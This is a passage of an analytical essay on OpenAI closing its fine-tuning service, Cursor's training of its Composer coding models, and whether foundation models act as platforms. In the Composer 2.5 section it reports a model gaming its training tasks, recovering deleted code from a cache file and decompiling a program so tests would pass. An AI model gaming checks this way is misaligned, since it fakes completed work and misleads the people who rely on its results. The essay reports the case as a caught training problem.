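The first half of this explanation is easy to believe. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o tuning, the uses it listed first were setting the structure and tone of answers and following complicated instructions, and newer models can do much of that from a prompt. OpenAI had also been steering customers toward prompting for some time. According to the AI Engineer conference's summary of a 2025 session, OpenAI's fine-tuning team recommended improving the prompt, the task and the tools first, and training only if there was still room for improvement. But the explanation doesn't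 cover tasks with unwritten conventions, where Šuppa and Kopčan still found a gain from training in 2026.

OpenAI's public notice has no usage figures, so it is hard to check whether demand for fine-tuning fell. It may well have, but OpenAI also controlled which models customers could tune. A customer complains in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, that supervised training was available only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement training only on o4-mini. By the time GPT-5.5 came out, customers had to choose between a tuned model from 2025 and a newer, better one they couldn't tune. Some who would have paid to tune GPT-5 presumably gave up on tuning, and OpenAI's usage figures would not distinguish them from customers who no longer needed it.

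This is the best-documented alternative to OpenAI's explanation, because the private test shows that OpenAI could tune GPT-5 for outside customers. The test doesn't explain why OpenAI never opened fine-tuning of its newer models to everyone.

OpenAI may have stopped offering fine-tuning because it was short of computing power. Requests for one customer's tuned model are harder to batch than requests for a general one. LoRA reduces the problem, since customers can share the frozen weights, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it serves tuned models. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) considers the closure sensible if one assumes an extreme shortage of processors. Some customers on the forum also guessed that there was a shortage, but neither they nor Latent Space had evidence from inside OpenAI. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% two months after the closure, which is weak evidence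 against a severe shortage, though the model may have become cheaper to run.

Upkeep is a somewhat better explanation. Customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024, and each one in use is a reason to keep an old base model running. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow for vendors as well as users. OpenAI was also dropping other products it had to maintain. In June 2026 it announced the end of Agent Builder, a visual tool for building AI agents that it had launched eight months earlier, and of Evals, its service for testing models. It withdrew its video-generation service for developers in September. OpenAI seems to be cutting back its product list, and ending fine-tuning fits that pattern, but the company hasn't said that upkeep was the reason.

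Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, by accident or on purpose, because the customer's training changes the same weights the provider trained to make the model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI ran continuous automated safety tests on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and monitored how customers used them, which added to the cost of offering the service. There is no direct evidence that safety prompted the closure, and OpenAI had accepted the risk for more than four years.

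On this evidence, OpenAI's reason is probably part of the explanation. Better general models removed the need for some fine-tuning, and OpenAI reduced demand further by refusing to open its newer models to it. Falling use then made the service an obvious one to cut.

### What customers can still buy

In May 2026, companies could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning, and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent, according to Sawers. Microsoft also sells fine-tuning and promotes it in *Beyond the Prompt*. Customers of these services don't have to run their own hardware, but those who tune Gemini or Claude never hold the weights, so they run the same risk as OpenAI's customers.

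OpenAI's decision doesn't affect open-weight models. Anyone with a suitable GPU can tune one with LoRA, and a company without the hardware can pay a specialist. One such specialist, Fireworks AI, runs open-weight models for other companies and worked with Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, on the largest training project described below. While Cursor trained its model on its own cluster, Fireworks ran copies of the model to produce practice attempts and replaced their weights after every training step.

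### How many companies fine-tune?

The best figure from a provider dates from April 2024, when OpenAI reported that "thousands of organizations" had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. The count covers only customers of OpenAI's self-serve service, and it measures training runs, not use. A company that trained 50 versions adds 50 to the total, whether it found a good one or abandoned them all. OpenAI gave no figure for models in daily use, or for customers who had tried prompting and stopped there.

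OpenAI assessed dozens of customers for custom models in late 2023 and early 2024, and admitted dozens to the GPT-5 test. Latent Space's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that about 80% of the AI engineering industry was probably moving away from fine-tuning anyway.

Counting only the companies that train models would also understate how many use tuned ones. Cursor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Any of them could use its tuned model without training anything.

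### Three customers OpenAI held up as examples

OpenAI's own success stories are a good test of how long a tuned model stays useful. The most ambitious was a model for Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. Harvey had tried prompts, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning, and found that general models reasoned well but knew too little case law. OpenAI then changed every step of its training process for Harvey, adding feedback from practising lawyers and the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. OpenAI reported that factual responses rose by 83% and that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

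Those gains are large, but OpenAI was selling the service, and it did not report what share of answers were factual before the 83% rise. The comparison is also out of date, because OpenAI switched off the original GPT-4 in October 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol in its place. Harvey would now have to compare any custom model with general models several generations newer, which could use retrieval to look up the case law that GPT-4 lacked.

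Cosine fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of software engineers at work. In August 2024 its assistant Genie scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time, and OpenAI used that lead to advertise fine-tuning. By October, about two months later, a general model had passed it.

SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, fine-tuned GPT-4 for customer service with OpenAI's help over several weeks. The model's conversation summaries improved by 35%, its recognition of what callers wanted improved by 33%, and satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the company's own customers describe their problems. General models have no obvious way to learn such details unless someone supplies them in a prompt.

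### How Cursor trained Composer

Cursor went much further than any of these customers. It released Composer, its first coding agent model, in October 2025, and did more training for each of the next two versions. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the third version in detail.

1. Cursor compared open-weight models on how well they predicted its own private code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of changing information. It chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests.
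2. It continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code, first in passages of 32,000 tokens and then in longer ones of 256,000. A short round of supervised training on coding tasks followed.
3. It used reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs. The model made several attempts at each job, and Cursor's software scored them for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice.

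Kimi had already seen a lot of code, so Cursor tested whether step 2 was worthwhile. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code after this pretraining earned higher rewards at the end.

Being an application company helped Cursor most in the third step. Each attempt ran on a separate virtual computer with the same file, search and command tools that a Cursor user has, and a copy of the company's production software handled the tool requests, so the model practised in the harness it would later work in. An outside provider could build realistic coding tasks, but it would not have Cursor's exact tools and prompts.

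Cursor also trained habits that a company would normally try to set with a prompt. It penalised the model for writing to-do items and leaving them unfinished. When the model began to put long passages of reasoning into code comments, Cursor added a reward to discourage that. To stop it from dawdling on simple requests, the score included a penalty for effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

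Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q are constants that set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort lowers the score by (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. If k were 1 and q were 0.5, the first unit would lower the score by about 1 point and the hundredth by about 0.1. An extra step therefore lowers the score noticeably on a quick fix but hardly at all in a job with hundreds of steps.

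Training a model can work better than adding instructions to its harness. On long jobs, an agent runs out of room in its prompt and has to summarise its work before it continues. A harness usually handles this with a separate instruction. Cursor instead used each job's final score to train the summaries as well, so that summaries that lost vital details became less likely. This consistently produced fewer errors than the separate instruction and used far fewer tokens.

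In 2023, Jeremy Howard, who founded the AI teaching group Fast.ai and helped invent modern fine-tuning, recommended that teams continue pretraining instead of fine-tuning, because he thought nobody knew how to fine-tune language models properly. Sawers describes OpenAI's withdrawal as exactly what Howard suggested. Cursor followed Howard's advice more closely, because OpenAI's alternative to fine-tuning was prompting rather than further training.

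### What the training achieved

The table gives percentage scores from Cursor's tests. CursorBench is a private set of tasks from Cursor engineers' work. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests command-line work. All models ran in Cursor's harness, except for Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench score, which comes from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

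| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base model) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Composer 2 beat its base model, Kimi, by 25 points on Cursor's own benchmark, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The SWE-bench gain shrinks to less than a point if we use the 73.0 that Moonshot reported for Kimi in a different harness. So the training helped most on work that resembled Cursor's, and some of Composer 2's advantage over Kimi came from fitting Cursor's tools.

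CursorBench may flatter Composer, because Cursor wrote the test, chose the scoring and trained its model for the same kind of job, and outsiders can't rerun it. Its tasks do have advantages over those in public tests, since they can't have leaked into other companies' training data and they look more like ordinary work. The typical request is 390 characters long and calls for changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. Still, the public scores, on which Composer 2 trailed GPT-5.4 by three to five points, are safer evidence that it was close to the best general models of the time.

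Composer 2 was much cheaper than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Cursor charged $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while The Decoder lists Opus 4.6 at $5 and $25, and GPT-5.4 at $2.50 and $15 for short prompts. The default was a faster version of Composer 2, which cost $1.50 and $7.50. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, attributed the lower price to specialisation, telling Bloomberg that the model would not help anyone do their taxes or write poems.

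### The dispute over the base model

Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. Moonshot employees examined the model and worked out where it came from, and Cursor confirmed their finding within two days. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. Cursor had a licence for commercial use through Fireworks, so the complaint was about disclosure.

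The question had come up before. Willison (2025) noticed that Cursor had announced the first Composer without saying whether it was built on an existing open-weight model. When someone asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied only that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, defended the company by saying that about a quarter of Composer 2's pretraining came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Build Fast with AI cites a Cursor chart that puts Moonshot's two rounds of work on Kimi at 7.5% of the computing each and Cursor's own training at 85%. By that measure, Cursor used more than five times as much computing power on the model as Moonshot.

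These shares are a poor guide to who contributed what. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to generate practice attempts, and it builds on what the model learned in pretraining. Cursor could not have started step 3 without a model that could already program. Still, an 85% share is far more than most people mean by fine-tuning, and "Composer" describes the result better than "a tuned Kimi".

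### Composer 2.5 and the sale to SpaceX

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, its training used 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2's. In one type of task, software removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. The model sometimes cheated. It once reconstructed a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a finished program to recover the missing code. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools and warns that training at this scale needs increasing care.

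Cursor also used hints in the prompt to train the new version. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist during a job with hundreds of steps, the mistake barely affects the final score, so ordinary reinforcement learning does little to correct it. Cursor inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the model's next-token probabilities changed. It then trained the model to produce those improved probabilities without the hint.

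Composer again scored near the leaders. It reached 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 63.2% on a revised CursorBench, matching Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that those two models scored 61.6% and 59.2% at their default settings. Cursor kept the standard price but doubled the price of the fast version to $3 and $15.

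By then Cursor wanted to stop depending on someone else's base model. In April 2026 it announced a partnership with SpaceX, the rocket company whose AI division makes the Grok models, and explained that its training had been "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, and Cursor (2026) told customers that it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs.

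The two companies had meanwhile begun to train a model from scratch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, it would be about as large as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, use 10 to 20 times the computing power of earlier Composers, and handle work beyond coding. In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, which Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* describes as built for coding, agentic tasks and knowledge work. Grok 4.6 followed in August. OpenAI then gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models.

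On November 30, the Cursor product became Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that it kept the harness that had made it popular, while Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a rebuilt agent design underneath.

Cursor is the usual example of an application company that succeeded by training its own model. Adapting an open-weight model brought it close to the frontier for a fraction of the price. Five months after releasing Composer 2, Cursor belonged to a company that makes foundation models. It said it had sought a partner because it couldn't get enough computing power to keep improving. Composer is good evidence that intensive training on a narrow field works, but much weaker evidence that an independent company can keep it up for long.

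### Has practice split in two?

Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI software, thinks companies have permanently divided into two groups. In this view, a tiny elite, including the coding-agent makers Cursor and Cognition, continuously trains models with its own staff and GPU clusters, while everyone else improves the harness and leaves the weights alone. Latent Space also reports that Cursor and Cognition have increased their training on open-weight models, and that Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a further-trained version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights.

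The elite group exists, and Cursor's Composer shows why it is small. Cursor needed to train the model on long jobs of hundreds of actions each, which required software to run huge numbers of virtual computers, a way to score the results automatically, and staff who could keep a trillion-weight model stable during training. Coding suits this approach unusually well because tests can check a program automatically. Few companies have both a product with so many users and a task that software can grade.

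The second group is less uniform than Voss suggests. Mastercard tuned a model's weights to handle transaction strings, but the work involves nothing like continuous reinforcement learning. A bank with a small trained complaint classifier would be in the same position. Companies like these tune a model once for a high-volume task and return to it when a better base model appears. They have no reason to announce this and never needed OpenAI's service, so commentary on the service's closure tends to miss them.

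Voss and Sawers also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Arize sells software for testing and monitoring harnesses, and Tessl, which published Sawers' article, sells tools for the same kind of work. Their description of what most AI engineers now do may well be right, since it fits the price cuts and the prompting results. But there is little evidence for "permanently". The reasons companies gave for tuning in 2021 faded in about four years, and a rise in prices or a better open-weight model could bring some of them back.

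The closure matters most to companies that relied on OpenAI for training, such as one that sorts customer messages with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Such a company can't take the model's weights elsewhere, but it should still have its training examples, which it can use to test GPT-6 Luna or tune an open-weight model.

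## Are foundation models platforms like mobile operating systems and browsers?

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that companies would build on a "small handful" of large models. He told Hoffman that these models would be one of the "genuine new technological platforms", the first since mobile, and that many new companies always start after such a platform appears. He doubted that startups training their own models from scratch would last.

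Altman also predicted a valuable middle layer of startups when Hoffman asked how to build a distinctive business on models that many companies can rent. Each startup would adapt an existing large model to a field such as medicine, through fine-tuning and other methods. It would then own that version of the model, which would improve over time through the startup's data flywheel.

In Altman's 2022 forecast, tuning keeps the companies on the platform from all being alike. People who now say that a few general models will serve as platforms usually mean that tuning will disappear. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, and Cursor, the application company that came closest to the middle layer Altman described, built its specialized model on an open-weight model from Moonshot. If companies don't tune, the platform comparison no longer explains how they would stay distinctive.

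### What economists mean by a platform

Economists usually define platforms more narrowly, but in everyday use, a platform is anything that other people build on. By the everyday definition, electricity and foundation models are both platforms.

*Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1999) describes a computing platform as a set of compatible components on which users build applications. Buyers and sellers coordinate around its technical standards. Once they have spent money on programs and skills that fit the standards, they are slow to leave, so leading platforms last a long time. A challenger usually starts with different customers, as the personal computer did while large firms still relied on mainframes.

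In *Platform Leadership* (2002), Annabelle Gawer and Michael Cusumano studied how Intel, Microsoft and Cisco came to lead their industries. They stress the platform owner's decisions about what to make itself, what to leave to outsiders, how far to open its interfaces and how to treat the firms that build on it. In later work they say a product can become a platform only if it performs an essential function in a larger system and is easy for outsiders to connect to.

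A model that a company reaches through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) meets both of those conditions. It does less well on a test from Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, whose *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) is about businesses, such as payment cards, that must attract two groups at once. In a follow-up paper they call a market two-sided if the split of the price between the groups affects the number of transactions, even when the total price stays the same.

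Suppose an app store charges users p_U and developers p_D per transaction. If 10 − 2p_U million users and 10 − p_D thousand developers take part, the number of possible pairings is the product of the two. If each side pays $3, there are 4 million users, 7,000 developers and 28 billion pairings. If users pay nothing and developers pay $6, there are 10 million users, 4,000 developers and 40 billion pairings. The owner collects $6 per transaction either way, but the second split brings in more business because users are more sensitive to price and developers want access to more users.

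An application company might pay a model provider one cent per request. If the provider billed the application company's customer for that cent instead, the application company could lower its own price by a cent, and no one would gain or lose money. Because it makes no difference which of them is billed, the provider is selling an input, much as a power company does. This is only roughly true when the application company charges a flat monthly fee, which it can't easily adjust for each request.

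The two-sided test matters because of network effects. Each new iPhone user makes the iPhone more attractive to developers, and each new app makes it more attractive to users. A rival phone has to attract both groups at once, even if its hardware is better.

A new application built on a model does little for the model's other customers. A law firm that uses Harvey's software gains little when a shop starts using the same provider's model to answer customers. The provider gains from size because it can process more requests together and spread the cost of training over more sales. These economies of scale, which steelmakers also have, favour a small number of suppliers but don't tie customers to any one of them.

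### The features side by side

The last two columns of the table distinguish between a model that companies rent through an API and ChatGPT, a consumer product that contains other firms' applications.

| | Mobile systems | Browsers | Models through an API | ChatGPT with apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls distribution? | The owner's app store, more strictly on iPhones than on Android | Nobody: a site needs only an address | The application company | OpenAI, which reviews, lists and recommends apps |
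| What does it cost to port an application? | Often a second version of the program | Usually small fixes | Little new code, but new tests and sometimes new prompts | Little for the basic connection, more for OpenAI's own features |
| Who uses several at once? | Most developers, few users | Users and sites | Many companies | Users can, and so can developers |
| Do more applications make it better? | Yes, strongly | They improve the web, and so every browser equally | Hardly | In principle |
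| What does the owner take? | Traditionally up to 30% of digital sales | Nothing from sites | A price per token | No share of sales announced |
| How stable is the interface? | Years | Decades | Years for the request format, often less than two for a model | Four formats since 2023 |

The API column differs most from the mobile column. Apple can reject an app, leaving its developer few other ways to reach iPhone users. A model provider can cut off a customer, but the customer still has its own users and can send their requests to another model. Apple's commission also rises with what a developer charges, while a model provider earns the same from a request whatever the application company charges for the answer.

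### What Netscape threatened to do to Windows

Browsers work quite differently from mobile operating systems, though people often group the two as earlier platforms. HTML, JavaScript and the other web languages are open standards that no single company owns. Website developers need no permission from browser makers and pay them no fee. Browser makers earn money in other ways, for example from search engines that pay to be the default.

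Netscape, the leading browser company of the mid-1990s, was also a potential threat to Windows. Windows owed much of its strength to the thousands of programs that ran only on it, and a new operating system would have started with almost none. Netscape's browser ran on Windows, Apple's computers and Unix machines. Programs written for it would have run on all three, and customers could then have chosen an operating system on price and quality. This was still mostly a prospect, because web pages of the time could do very little, but Microsoft took it seriously enough to fight Netscape in ways that led to an antitrust case.

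This prospect later came true. Much office software now runs in a browser, so a user can open the same document on a Mac, a Windows laptop or a cheap machine that runs little besides a browser.

Some people expect model routers to do the same to AI providers. A router is a program or service that takes requests in one format and sends each to one of many models. It can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, or move to a second provider when the first fails. Routers are easy to build partly because, as interviewer Ben Thompson put it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, everyone copied OpenAI's API. To switch models, an application company often needs to change little more than an address and a model's name.

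But the parallel between routers and Netscape is weaker than it looks. Netscape threatened Windows because it could have made Windows' exclusive programs irrelevant, whereas very few applications work with only one language model. Customers could already switch models, so a router increases price competition rather than freeing them from lock-in.

A router is also in a weaker position than Netscape, which could run on Windows without supplies from Microsoft. A router has nothing to offer unless model providers keep selling to it, and OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. Models that share a format can also differ in quality. GPT-5.6 Luna matched a much more expensive model on most professional work but fell far behind it on long documents, so a router that switched between the two on price would have served some customers badly.

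### How often do companies switch?

Many companies multi-home, meaning they use several competing suppliers at once. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier.

Fewer companies move an application that already works to another provider. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in the same year that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed provider over the previous twelve months, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had changed nothing. Both surveys are small, come from firms with a stake in the market, and predate the price cuts of 2026. Their results are consistent if companies choose different models for different jobs and then keep each job with the same provider.

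Most of the cost of switching models is testing. Suppose a bank sends GPT-6.2 Astra 450,000 requests a month, each with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5 would save 0.8 cents a request, or $3,600 a month. If rewriting the prompts and rerunning the tests costs $10,000, the bank would recover that in under three months. A bank with 20,000 requests a month would save $160 a month and need more than five years, so it would have little reason to switch.

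Good records make it easier to switch models. Logic switched to a new model in the week it came out because its tests were ready, and prompts that GEPA had optimised on a small Qwen model also raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores. Agents make switching harder. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, companies that had spent time fitting instructions and safeguards to one model for multi-step jobs were more reluctant to change it, since a small difference in one step can spoil the later ones.

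Switching costs like these resemble those of changing a parts supplier, which also means checking every part again. Unlike the costs that made Windows so hard to leave, they don't grow when other companies choose the same supplier.

### Building on interfaces that change

The owner of a lasting platform keeps old programs working. Pages from the 1990s still open in current browsers. Mobile systems drop old apps sooner. Apple stopped running older 32-bit apps in 2017, but developers had years of warning. OpenAI's record with its developer tools is much shorter. The dates in the table come from OpenAI.

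| Tool | What it did | Notice | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | Kept conversations and files for a developer's assistant | August 2025 | August 26, 2026 |
| Agent Builder | Let developers design agents on a visual canvas | June 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| Evals | Tested models on a developer's own cases | June 2026 | November 30, 2026 |
| Reusable prompts | Stored prompts on OpenAI's servers | June 2026 | November 30, 2026 |

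The Assistants API lasted less than three years, and developers who adopted it at the start had to migrate twice because OpenAI replaced the first version in 2024. Agent Builder was available for less than fourteen months.

Models change just as fast. When OpenAI switched off several early versions of GPT-4 in March 2026, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. It then scheduled the original GPT-5 for removal on December 11, 2026, so a customer who waited until March and chose GPT-5 had to move again in less than nine months. Preview models can be removed with about two weeks' notice.

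Retirements do less harm than this list suggests, because the most basic interface has hardly changed. Thompson noted in 2025 that OpenAI would maintain its older Chat Completions interface, which rivals had copied, because so many people had built on it. A company that sends plain requests and keeps everything else in its own software can change models by editing a line and running its tests. Retirements hurt companies that let OpenAI store their conversations, prompts or tests.

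Some of the replacements OpenAI recommends make those customers less dependent on it. OpenAI tells users of reusable prompts to move the text into their own code, and points users of Evals to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Former users of the Assistants API get a new OpenAI service for storing conversations, so they stay as dependent as before.

An operating system owner who wanted to lock in developers would have kept these tools, since stored prompts and conversations are hard to move. OpenAI may have decided they weren't worth maintaining while its models and products were changing so quickly. Either way, cautious developers have good reason to use as little of a provider's tooling as possible, which makes it harder for any provider to gain the kind of hold over developers that Microsoft had.

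### OpenAI's first app store

Altman does not seem to regard the model as the platform. When Thompson asked in 2025 whether a site with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be more valuable in five years, Altman chose the site. He compared advanced AI to the transistor, which spread into everything but did not by itself set any company apart, and he expected all but the best models to become interchangeable. He thought OpenAI would be a platform more like Google, whose sign-in people use around the web, than like an operating system.

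ChatGPT fits the word "platform" better, because it has its own users, whom developers want to reach. OpenAI has tried several times to attract developers. It introduced its first plugins in early 2023 and announced custom GPTs that November. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose with instructions, files and connections to other services, and making one takes no programming. Heath (2023), in *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI*, described the planned store for them as an ambitious move. By the time the store opened in January 2024, people had made more than three million GPTs, and OpenAI had promised to pay American builders based on how much people used their GPTs.

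OpenAI's GPT Store did not match the success of Apple's App Store. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT with Codex-powered ‘workspace agents’ for teams* notes that custom GPTs "haven't been a key feature" of ChatGPT. This is probably because most of them were little more than a page of instructions, which anyone could copy, and a better general model could often do the same job without them. An iPhone app, by contrast, contains a working program that a better iPhone doesn't replace.

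OpenAI is phasing out GPTs and says personal accounts can no longer create them. For the business version, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists October 26, 2026 as the end of new GPTs in most workspaces and December 11 as the standard retirement date. Some government customers and companies with an approved delay have until February 11, 2027. OpenAI wants builders to move their work to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps. On OpenAI's forum for GPT builders, a thread about losing access in the move had 112 replies and more than 4,300 views by mid-November.

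Even before that, GPT builders had less secure access to models than API customers. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* let business customers use GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until April 3, 2026, while it stayed available through the API.

### Applications inside ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI tried again with apps that run inside a conversation. A user who asks for a playlist or a hotel can get an interactive panel from Spotify or Booking.com without leaving the chat. In *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, OpenAI offered developers access to more than 800 million people. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Axios that it could become a "sort of operating system" if OpenAI let people build into it (*OpenAI's push to make ChatGPT the new OS*, 2025). Altman had said that spring, in Sequoia's *LIVE*, that OpenAI had not yet worked out what would make it a platform for developers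 and might need a few tries.

In December 2025 OpenAI opened ChatGPT app submissions to all developers. Like Apple, it reviews each app against its guidelines before listing it (VentureBeat, *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs*). At first, users had to call an app by name or pick it from a menu, but OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* also describes experiments with suggesting apps based on the conversation and the user's habits. Whoever decides which app appears when a user asks for a hotel has considerable power over hotel sites. Developers had few ways to earn money from their apps: they could link to their own sites to sell physical goods, and OpenAI was still considering other options, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025).

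Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 apps in ChatGPT after six months but called the start "sluggish", based on interviews with app makers. The apps were hard to find, and the partner companies had limited what the apps could do. Apple's store had more than 15,000 apps about six months after it opened in 2008. Developers then had no other good way to reach iPhone users, whereas Spotify and Booking.com already have popular apps of their own and may not want ChatGPT to come between them and their customers.

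OpenAI made a stronger attempt to become a platform at its developer conference on September 29, 2026. Shipper (2026) describes the main changes in *Vibe Check*. Plugin extensions let developers put a full application inside ChatGPT, where people can find it through a directory and automatic recommendations. The Marketplace lets eligible large customers buy approved software from other firms with money they have already committed to OpenAI. Paying ChatGPT users can also use their subscription's AI allowance inside about 15 partner products.

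That last feature is the closest OpenAI has come to a two-sided business by Rochet and Tirole's test. Normally, a software company such as Notion, one of the partners, pays a provider for the AI in its product and recovers the cost from its customers. Under the new arrangement, a customer's ChatGPT subscription covers some of that cost. This shifts part of the price from the developer to the user and probably increases use, because users who haven't used up their allowance pay nothing extra for another request. It also gives the partner a reason to prefer ChatGPT subscribers, and subscribers a reason to keep their subscriptions. Altman had described this idea to Thompson a year and a half earlier.

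ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, up from 800 million a year before. 張 (2026), in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*, a Chinese-language summary of the coverage, reports that OpenAI's new agents can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and that OpenAI has more than 30 Marketplace partners, including Adobe, Salesforce and Harvey. That app count may not be comparable with Bloomberg's 300, since a connection that lets an agent read a file is much simpler than an app with its own panel. OpenAI announced no billing system or revenue share like those of app stores, so a developer can't yet sell software through ChatGPT as easily as through Apple.

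### Can ChatGPT hold its developers?

According to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026), apps in ChatGPT run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets a model use outside tools, and payments go through Stripe. A developer who has built an MCP connection for ChatGPT can offer much of it to users of Claude and other assistants. Haldar built a simple app and found that OpenAI had added its own conventions to the standard (*The Birth of a New Platform*). An app that relies more on those conventions takes more work to move to another assistant.

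This arrangement looks more like the web than the iPhone, but a browser maker knows little about its users' needs, while ChatGPT can store years of a person's conversations and preferences. Altman told Thompson that people would carry this memory with them when they signed in elsewhere. A user who moved to a rival assistant would have to leave much of it behind or rebuild it. If ChatGPT keeps its users for the long term, this memory is more likely to be the reason than exclusive apps.

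ChatGPT also depends on other companies' platforms. Most people reach it on a phone or computer whose operating system belongs to Apple, Google or Microsoft, and Axios notes that all three want to extend their positions into AI. OpenAI is therefore in roughly the position Netscape was in. If people book hotels and edit documents inside ChatGPT, they will care less about which phone they own, which gives those three companies a strong reason to resist.

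Earlier attempts to put applications inside a popular service have had mixed results. Facebook opened itself to outside developers in 2007, and games such as FarmVille drew huge audiences. Thompson argues that the move to mobile phones forced Facebook to stop being a platform and that it did better as a result, because a company that holds its users' attention earns more from advertising than from hosting other firms' products. He doubts that OpenAI can do both. WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, is the best evidence that such attempts can succeed. It introduced small programs that run inside its app in 2017, and its owner Tencent reported more than 400 million daily users of them in 2020. WeChat already had a payment system that most of its users relied on, which OpenAI lacks.

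Miller (2026), in *There's an AI app store waiting to happen*, finds hope in Apple's history. The first iPhone had no app store because Apple meant to write the useful software itself, and Steve Jobs had to be persuaded otherwise. Miller thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are at that stage now, adding feature after feature to products that no single company can complete. OpenAI is further along, since it announced its plugin extensions eleven days before Miller's piece. It has so far struggled to give outside firms enough reason to put their best work inside ChatGPT. The September figures cover users, partners and connected apps, but not how often people use an outside company's app in ChatGPT or how much they spend there.

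## What happens when a model provider competes with the companies that build on it?

The companies that sell access to foundation models also sell finished products made with them. Anthropic supplies Claude to makers of coding tools and sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI also supplies its models to these companies and sells its own agent, Codex. An application company can therefore depend on a supplier that is also one of its closest competitors.

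### How a supplier can squeeze its customers

A provider has a good idea which applications are succeeding because it bills them every month. Even if its terms forbid it to train on a customer's requests, it can still see when that customer's use grows tenfold. It also sets the price, decides whom to supply, and can add a similar product to a subscription many people already have.

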